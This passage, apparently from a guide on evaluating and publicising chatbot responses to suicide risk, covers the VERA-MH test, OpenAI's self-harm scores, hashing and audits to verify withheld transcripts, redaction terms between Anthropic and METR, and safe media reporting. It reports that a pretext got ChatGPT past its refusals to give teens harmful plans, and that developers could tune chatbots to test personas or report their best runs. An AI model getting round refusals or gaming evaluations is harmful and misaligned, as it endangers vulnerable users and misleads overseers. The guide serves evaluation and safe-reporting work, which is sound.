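*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) lets others repeat a test without a fixed list of prompts. It describes 100 personas with different ages, levels of suicide risk, degrees of isolation and recent troubles. An AI model plays each persona in two new conversations with the chatbot being tested. Another model then judges the conversations by working through up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no, such as whether the chatbot failed to do something important. The code, rubric and personas are public. A full test of one chatbot costs about $220, so a university or a small charity could repeat it after every major update.

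Belli and colleagues warn that even with an open test like VERA-MH, a developer could tune its chatbot to the fixed personas, or run the test several times and report the best score. They say someone independent needs to verify which version of the code and which settings produced a published result. The companies that provide the models playing the user and the judge can also change those models without notice. And because VERA-MH evaluates only the chatbot's text, it would miss a fault like the disappearing crisis banner in ChatGPT Health.

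OpenAI published much less about its own tests. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October 2025 versions of ChatGPT's default model, using an AI grader to judge whether responses broke OpenAI's policies. The share that didn't rose from 0.874 to 0.933 on prompts about self-harm intent and from 0.805 to 0.890 on prompts about self-harm instructions. OpenAI chose difficult cases for these tests, as it did in its October 2025 post.

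OpenAI had good reason to withhold the responses to requests for instructions. It had less reason to leave out the number of prompts, the full rubric and the grader's error rate, which would help nobody to hurt themselves. Chance could explain the rise from 0.805 to 0.890 if OpenAI used 100 prompts once each, but almost certainly not if it used 1,000. In the addendum, OpenAI also reports a 65% to 80% reduction in responses that fell short of the behaviour it wanted, but the two self-harm scores imply reductions of only 47% and 44%. These may be different measurements, and OpenAI doesn't explain how they relate. The addendum's table of jailbreak tests has no row for self-harm.

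The comparison is a little unfair, because VERA-MH is a tool for others to use and the addendum reports on a product update. Still, OpenAI could have published everything a reader needs to assess its figures without releasing any conversations.

### Whether the responses exist

None of this would expose an evaluator who invented the responses, so someone outside the team has to see the originals.

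The developer can often confirm withheld results most easily, because it can look up the conversations in its own records if the team supplies the account name and the time of each one. This fails if the developer has deleted the records or prefers to stay silent. Maple and colleagues also advise against relying on a developer's word alone.

Controlled access lets other researchers apply to read the transcripts. It can fail unnoticed if the team turns down its critics, takes months to reply, or breaks up after the project ends. The Chatbot X team should publish its conditions for access, promise a decision within a set time such as 30 days, and report how many applications it has refused. An institution such as a university library or a suicide research centre should hold the files, so access doesn't depend on reaching one author. Applicants should read the transcripts on a secure system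 without downloading them, since every extra copy could leak.

Access on request doesn't help readers if nobody applies, so the team should also invite an outside auditor to check the evidence before publication. The auditor needs clinical knowledge and should have no ties to the team, the developer or a competitor. The auditor should choose which transcripts to check, because the team can hide its mistakes if it selects them.

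An auditor needs to read some of the conversations that the team passed, as well as the failures. In the three scenarios that asked Chatbot X for method information, the team counted 58 failures in 600 conversations. An auditor could read all 58 to check for false alarms, plus a random 100 of the 542 passes to check for missed failures. If the auditor found none in those 100, the rule of three would put the likely maximum rate of missed failures at 3%, or about 16 of the 542. The paper should print the auditor's conclusions unedited, including any disagreements.

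A cryptographic hash helps show that the team hasn't altered the evidence since a certain date. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown file from its string, or to find two files with the same string. The team can therefore publish the string and keep the file private. If there is a dispute later, the auditor calculates the file's hash again and compares it with the published one.

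For Chatbot X, the procedure would be:

1. Save each of the 1,000 conversations as a separate numbered file.
2. Add a long random string to each file, different every time, and keep it secret.
3. Calculate a hash for each file.
4. Send the developer the list of 1,000 hashes with the first report on 11 January, and print the list in the paper's appendix.
5. Let the auditor pick conversations by number and check that each file matches its hash.

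Adding a long random string to the file before hashing it is essential in self-harm work. Suppose the team published a sentence with one word redacted, along with an ordinary hash of the full sentence. A reader could fill in every method they could think of, hash each version, and identify METHOD E when one matched. With the random string included, guessing the word is no longer enough, because the reader would have to guess the string too.

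Hashing every conversation prevents the team from secretly dropping inconvenient ones after 11 January, but the team could have dropped some before then. A hash also can't prove that Chatbot X wrote the text, because an invented transcript can be hashed too. Proving that requires the developer's records or a witness who watches part of the test. Nobody can check a hash without the original file, so the team should keep the 111 farewell notes it planned to destroy at least until the audit is over.

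### Who decides what to redact

Evaluators who test a public chatbot control their own reports. Evaluators who work inside a company can see unreleased models or private records, but the company usually wants a say in what they publish.

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't make all its safety evidence public, because some could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The company therefore shows the evidence to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto those conclusions. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can require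 METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the following month, describes a broader power. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and in return METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. A year earlier, METR (2025) assessed the redactions in one of Anthropic's own reports and found them accurately marked and, on balance, justified.

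OpenAI has supported outside testing of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and it lets the outside teams use their own methods. Evaluators also need written terms on who controls the published report, because being free to choose their methods doesn't settle that.

METR's right to describe redactions has already proved useful. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares what Anthropic told the public with what it told METR about how much AI was speeding up its research. The public report said the speed-up was not yet a factor of two, while the private version put it just below two and added that it might plausibly be higher. Brinsa rightly complains that the public received METR's verdict without the evidence, but without METR's review the public might never have learned that the two versions differed.

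SE Gyges (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. The essay appeared a month before Anthropic announced its terms, but a promise not to veto reports doesn't answer the last point if the company can end access. An evaluator who depends on a developer's goodwill may also soften a report without being asked.

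Anthropic gave two reasons for secrecy, safety and commercial interest. A self-harm evaluator should distinguish between them in any contract. Otherwise, a company could remove an embarrassing failure rate and say it did so to protect vulnerable readers.

| Material | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Method detail | Either side can insist on removing it |
| Information that could identify a user | Either side can insist on removing it |
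| Trade secrets | The developer, which must give a reason the evaluator can publish |
| Failure counts, dates, product versions and scoring rules | The evaluator; the developer can correct errors but not remove the figures |

The contract should also limit any delay to a fixed number of days and name a neutral person to settle disputes over what counts as a trade secret. The evaluator should always be free to state that the developer redacted something and whether a conclusion depends on it. If a developer won't accept that, the evaluator is better off refusing access and testing the version everyone else uses.

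## Press releases, interviews and news coverage

The Chatbot X team plans to publish on 25 February, and most people who hear about the paper will do so through the news. The team can't write those stories, but it can decide what reporters receive and when. It works in this order:

1. 18 February: write the press release and its headline, and ask the developer for a statement.
2. 19 February: decide what reporters may see, and put the conditions in writing.
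3. 22 February: brief a few reporters who agree to publish nothing before the 25th.
4. During the briefings: answer questions about methods with replies prepared in advance.
5. 25 February: publish the paper, the release and the data page together.
6. For the next two weeks: monitor the coverage.
7. Ask for corrections on the day an error appears.

Asking for the developer's statement early gets it into the first version of a story. Axios updated its article on Transluce's tests to add replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, so its earliest readers did not see them.

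### The release and its headline

If the developer manages only a partial fix, the release could begin like this:

> **Chatbot X's crisis safeguards still fail after an update**
>
> In one of five test scenarios, Chatbot X gave dangerous answers in 11 of 200 conversations on 15 February, down from 38 before an update. The users were invented, and the test covered only one version of the product. Anyone in distress can call or text 988 in the United States, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland.

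The result, the main limitation and the helplines are all in the first three sentences because some websites copy only that much.

Mixed results are harder to put in a headline. On 31 August 2026, Transluce published tests of 77 variants of AI models released between May 2024 and July 2026. It used 157 simulated users, and automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with over 30 clinical experts. Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. The newest reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for older models such as GPT-4o. But recent models would still help with creative writing about suicide when details suggested that the user was writing about themselves.

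Axios put the improvement in its headline, "Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk". International Business Times did the same in *Chatbots Are Getting Better at Spotting Suicide Risk* (2026), but its full headline added that significant gaps remain. Jordan News put the failure in its headline, *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots*, although its article reports the improvement first. Axios also ran the story in a newsletter that day, keeping the positive headline for the item but titling the whole newsletter *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026). In the newsletter, Fried and Mills wrote that leading models were "less likely" than earlier ones to encourage suicide, while the web version has "far less likely".

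Transluce found that newer models respond better to users in obvious crisis, but the positive headlines credit chatbots with identifying risk, which they still do badly. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios that models "aren't great at detecting" distress behind a practical request. Axios may also have overstated how common this failure is. It reported that most models were too willing to help with tasks such as creative writing and farewell notes, whereas Transluce says recent models rarely give practical help with preparing for death, such as farewell notes. Both can be true if Axios was counting the older models.

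An announcement can reasonably lead with either the improvement in newer chatbots or the gap that remains. The improvement is the larger result, but the gap matters more to someone deciding whether to rely on a chatbot. Transluce titled its announcement "Announcing Transluce's Mental Health Evaluation", which left reporters to choose which finding to lead with. A headline such as "Newer chatbots handle obvious crises better but still miss subtler ones" would have given them both findings and named the right skill.

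A headline about improvement also needs a caveat that Transluce put in a footnote. Transluce could test the older models only through the API, because the companies had removed them from their apps. The safeguards in those apps may have made the older models safer for ordinary users than they were in the test.

In October, TIME published *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), about a different study that the researchers had given to no other outlet. The article summarises the study as showing that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to resources. Someone who saw this headline a few weeks after Axios's could easily conclude that the research contradicts itself. The two studies tested different things, so readers can't tell from the headlines which is right. Evaluators can reduce this confusion by naming the behaviour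 they measured and giving a count, because "often" could mean almost any rate.

### What reporters may see

The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of test conversations before publishing its story about CCDH's *Fake Friend* report. This let its reporters describe a pattern that a few excerpts chosen by CCDH might not have shown. According to the story, republished by PBS, ChatGPT typically warned the invented teenagers against risky activity before giving them detailed, personalised plans, and frequently shared a crisis hotline. The reporters could also describe the tone of the farewell notes without quoting them.

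The AP read three hours of conversation, which could not confirm that more than half of 1,200 responses were harmful, and it attributed that classification to CCDH. The story doesn't explain who chose the conversations. It also reports that ChatGPT gave further information unprompted "nearly half the time", without giving the total. *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis*, an Education Week article (Vilcarino, 2025), gives the figure as 47% of the 638 harmful responses, which is about 300, or a quarter of all the responses. Reporters need a one-page sheet of figures with their totals, even if they have spent hours reading transcripts.

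The AP told readers it was not repeating the language of the self-harm poems or suicide notes, or the details of the harmful information. It left out the poems and notes but printed the pretext that had got past ChatGPT's refusals, a researcher's request for a more graphic post about self-harm, a quantity from an extreme diet and the names of several drugs. The editors seem to have been stricter about suicide than about the other harms. The story ended with a helpline, and the AP disclosed its licensing agreement with OpenAI.

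Private review of the unredacted transcripts is worth offering to reporters, because it gives them grounds to believe a finding without printing the evidence. The written conditions for the review should cover every type of harm in the transcripts and keep prompts, quantities and ways around refusals out of the story. Some news organisations won't let a source set conditions on what they print, but their reporters can still see the redacted version.

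For Chatbot X, the reporter picks conversations by number, and the team shows them on its own screen with the method detail removed. The reporter may read a few farewell notes but not copy them, and nobody in the press sees METHOD E. A reporter usually can't judge whether a response about methods is dangerous, so the outside auditor should be available to answer that question.

Other organisations have been more open. CCDH's chief executive told Education Week that the full transcripts were in its reports or "available from our research team", and the article includes no conditions for getting them. Transluce announced that it was releasing a dataset of its 50,000-plus transcripts, along with over a million judging results, the personas and the scoring rules. Its description of the dataset includes nothing about redaction or conditions of access.

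Critics can check Transluce's judges against the original conversations, which is much better evidence than three hours of selected reading. But Transluce's findings imply that some conversations contain farewell notes and other harmful responses, and it tested older models that behaved worse. If the transcripts are unredacted and open to anyone, releasing them creates a risk that Transluce could have avoided by publishing only the scores and safe personas and asking researchers to apply for the rest. Reporters can cite such a dataset without linking to it.

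### Briefing reporters

A press conference may attract more coverage than a team wants. John, Hawton and colleagues (2017), in *Newspaper reporting on a cluster of suicides in the UK*, examined 577 newspaper articles about suicides among young people in one area. Coverage peaked twice, and the second, larger peak came the day after an international press conference held to warn about harmful reporting. The researchers suggest that the conference could have caused this peak, though they think the later articles may have been less harmful. Separate briefings for a few health and technology reporters are easier to control and leave time to explain what the team has withheld.

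The closest advice on talking to reporters was written for police officers, coroners, medical examiners and public health press officers, who also know details that reporters want. *Best Practices for Medico-Legal Professionals Who Work with the Media*, by Reidenberg, Sinyor and Niederkrotenthaler, recommends having only a few talking points. It says speakers should never raise the method first, because reporters may then think it is important and put it first too. Speakers should give a helpline and a message of hope, such as that most people get through a suicidal crisis. They may explain why they are withholding something, but should avoid calling suicide "contagious", because some people take that to mean it spreads like a cold.

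Some of this advice needs adapting for chatbot tests. Reidenberg and colleagues warn against giving the press data on methods, because high or low numbers might influence readers. The equivalent for a chatbot test is a ranking of methods by how readily the chatbot discusses them. Reidenberg and colleagues also prefer numbers of suicides to rates, because many people find rates hard to understand. But a test result needs to give both the number of harmful responses and the total number of responses, because "638 harmful responses" alone could sound like 638 people harmed.

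The warning against calling a method novel is hardest to follow in an interview, because refusing to answer can reveal the answer. If the team says "no" about METHODS A to D and "no comment" about METHOD E, the reporter will know that something new exists. The team therefore has to give the same reply whenever a reporter asks if a method is new.

| Question | Prepared answer |
|---|---|
| Which methods did it discuss? | "We don't name them, because people at risk may read your story. It compared methods in 11 of 200 conversations." |
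| Can you tell me off the record? | "No. The independent auditor has read the originals and can tell you whether our description is fair." |
| Did it come up with anything new? | "We never say whether information was new or already known, in any of our tests." |
| How did you get it to answer? | "The prompts that are safe to print are in the paper. The developer has the others." |
| Has this chatbot killed anyone? | "Our test can't answer that. The users were invented, and suicide has many causes." |

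Everyone who might speak to the press needs these answers, including the university's press office and the lead author. In the ChatGPT Health case, the lead author repeated the method to the press.

### A story that could help readers

Stories of recovery slightly reduced suicidal thoughts in trials, so the team can help reporters include one. It could ask a suicide-prevention charity whether someone who has come through a crisis and already works with the media would like to be interviewed. The story would describe what helped and whom the person told, without naming a method. A clinician could explain how to ask a friend about suicidal thoughts and where to go for help.

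Reporters also need to know what a good response does, such as taking the person seriously, asking whether they are in danger now and urging them to contact someone they trust. A release shouldn't count a response as a success if that response gives a hotline number but still supplies harmful material.

Nobody has tested whether a news story about chatbots can protect readers in this way. A recovery story that credits a chatbot could harm readers by encouraging them to depend on a product that fails in other conversations. Stories about help from other people avoid this problem.

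Critics of the companies could object that all this softens the story. Companies do seize on good news, as when OpenAI told Axios that Transluce's report "shows encouraging progress". A short article may also not have room for both a recovery story and the details of a failure. In that case, the recovery story should be cut before the failure count or the helpline, because the recovery story's likely benefit is small.

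But well-chosen good responses strengthen the criticism. In the first scenario, Chatbot X gave a helpline in 138 of 200 conversations and left it out in 62. Since the product can give a helpline, the developer can't claim that the task is technically impossible. A competitor that gave one in 198 of 200 conversations would make the result more embarrassing. The recovery story doesn't defend the company either, because it is about someone who got help elsewhere.

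### Deaths and lawsuits

Most news stories about chatbots and mental health begin with a tragedy, and often a lawsuit, rather than a test. A review by Chung and colleagues in *JMIR Mental Health* covered 71 such stories, drawn from the first 100 Google News results for each of several searches. The stories appeared between September 2025 and January 2026, 48 of them in the United States. Of the 61 with complete coding, 35 (57%) reported suicide as the outcome and 12 reported psychiatric hospitalisation. Of the 21 stories about minors, 19 described a death.

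The abstract calls the 61 articles "cases", but the review covers 36 separate cases, so several articles about the same death are each counted in the 57%. The search terms included "ChatGPT suicide", which would also have raised the share. The figure fairly describes what someone searching for these stories would find, but not what usually happens to people who use chatbots. Chung and colleagues warn that media reports can't establish cause and that their percentages don't measure risk, because nobody counted the users who came to no harm.

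Only 4 of the 71 articles explicitly noted another possible explanation for the harm, and 18 included crisis resources. Chung and colleagues rated 29 of the headlines alarmist. An evaluator interviewed for such a story can therefore help by mentioning other possible causes and asking the reporter to print a helpline.

At least 42 of the 71 articles mentioned a lawsuit. Chung and colleagues suggest that litigation gives reporters a structured story, people to name and documents such as chat transcripts. In the United States, court filings are generally public unless a judge seals them, so reporters can quote a chat log that no careful evaluator would print. Being public does not make the log safer to read, and readers may identify with the real person who wrote it. Lawyers chose the excerpts to win a case, and the rest of the conversation may give a different impression.

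Evaluators who mention a lawsuit should say what kind of content the chat log contains, attribute the claims to the people making them, and report the company's answer. Northeastern University's news story about its researchers' 2026 tests attributed the claims and included the company's answer. It reported that the parents of a 16-year-old alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI called the death "tragic" but denied responsibility. But opening with the lawsuit was a poor choice because it framed the results around the boy's death, although the worst failures in the tests concerned conditions other than suicide.

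Reporters may also ask an evaluator whether a chat log quoted in a lawsuit is typical. The evaluator can usually answer only for the versions they tested. A model from 2024 may no longer be available in its original app, in which case nobody can repeat the conversation under the same conditions.

If a lawyer wants to use the Chatbot X transcripts as evidence, the team should consult its own lawyer first. The team can propose filing a redacted version and asking the judge to seal the originals. Otherwise, a court exhibit could make METHOD E public even though the team kept it out of the paper, the press release and every interview.

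### Monitoring and corrections

On publication day, the team should search for the product's name, the paper's title and distinctive phrases from the release. Many outlets may run the same agency story, each under its own headline. PBS ran the AP's text on *Fake Friend* under a headline that used the word "suicide", while Euronews used "self-harm" in *ChatGPT gives teens dangerous advice on drugs, dieting, and self-harm, study warns* (2025). CBS News' headline, *ChatGPT gave alarming advice on drugs, eating disorders*, used neither word but still conveyed that the chatbot was dangerous.

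Rewritten stories need more attention than reprints because they can drop the original article's precautions. The Business Standard's *New report reveals ChatGPT's alarming responses to teens on sensitive issues* reworded an AP article, keeping the diet quantity, the drug names and the pretext but omitting the helpline note. It also changed a direct quotation from CCDH's chief executive, from "I started crying" to "It brought me to tears".

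The team should ask for corrections in order of danger:

1. Method detail, or a prompt that still works. Telephone the news desk and ask for its removal within hours.
2. A wrong figure, date or version, or a claim that the test involved real users.
3. A missing helpline.
4. Wording that guidelines advise against.

Vilcarino's Education Week article has two examples of the less urgent kind. It uses the phrase "committed suicide", which treats suicide like a crime. Reidenberg and colleagues recommend "died by suicide" instead. The article also omits "Digital" from CCDH's name, calling it the "Center for Countering Hate". An editor could fix both in a minute, and a polite email with the replacement words is more likely to succeed than a lecture on reporting standards.

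Requests to remove method detail should always be private, because a public complaint would point readers to the passage before the editor had removed it. The team should identify the passage by paragraph number instead of copying it into the email, then check that the detail has also gone from the headline, image caption and social media preview. If the error came from a news agency, the agency needs to send a correction to every outlet that took the story.

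### Scoring the coverage

Scoring every article against the same list gives a fairer picture than relying on memory, because a team that has read 30 articles tends to remember the worst one. PRINTQUAL, an instrument based on an earlier Samaritans guideline and research on suicide coverage, lists 19 signs of poor reporting and 4 of good reporting. A rater marks each as present (1) or absent (0). John and colleagues studied 577 articles and found a median of 3 signs of poor reporting and 1 of good reporting. Only 76 articles (13%) told readers where to find information or advice.

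Jarvis, Alves and colleagues (2025) adapted the instrument for online news in *Development of the PRINTQUAL-Web Tool*. They used 342 articles about one British celebrity's suicide to choose 18 poor-quality and 4 good-quality items, and experts gave the items different weights. A simpler scorecard for Indian newspapers, described in *Application of a Scorecard Tool for Assessing and Engaging Media*, has ten poor-quality and ten good-quality items, all weighted equally, and averages the scores for each newspaper.

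All three are for stories about suicides or suicide attempts, so the Chatbot X team would have to drop items such as the one about photographs of the person who died, and add some about chatbots. The adapted scores would not be comparable with published ones. The invented tally below uses three items from PRINTQUAL and two that the team added, which are marked with an asterisk. Story B is a rewrite of story A.

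| Item | Story A | Story B | Story C | Story D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor: explicit details of a method | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Poor: phrase that guidelines advise against | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor: prompt or harmful output quoted* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Poor items** | **1** | **2** | **0** | **1** |
| Good: source of help | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Good: makes clear that the users were invented* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
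| **Good items** | **2** | **0** | **1** | **1** |

Story D needs the most urgent response because it printed method detail, even though story B has the worst totals. Weighting the items would help, but a total can still hide a single serious error. Method detail should therefore prompt a call to the editor, however the story scores on the other items.

Two people should score each article separately. Trained raters agreed well on most PRINTQUAL items (a kappa of at least 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but less well on three (at least 0.60). One of the three was whether an article gave explicit details of a method, which is the item the team most needs to score correctly.

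Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge that their tool doesn't measure an article's prominence or number of readers, so the team should record both where it can. A good score shows only that the reporter followed more of the advice, and the article may still have done harm.

The tally is most useful for finding the team's own mistakes. Three of the four stories did not make clear that the users were invented, although this was in the release's second sentence. This suggests the point was too easy to cut, so the team could put "in simulated tests" in the headline of its next release.
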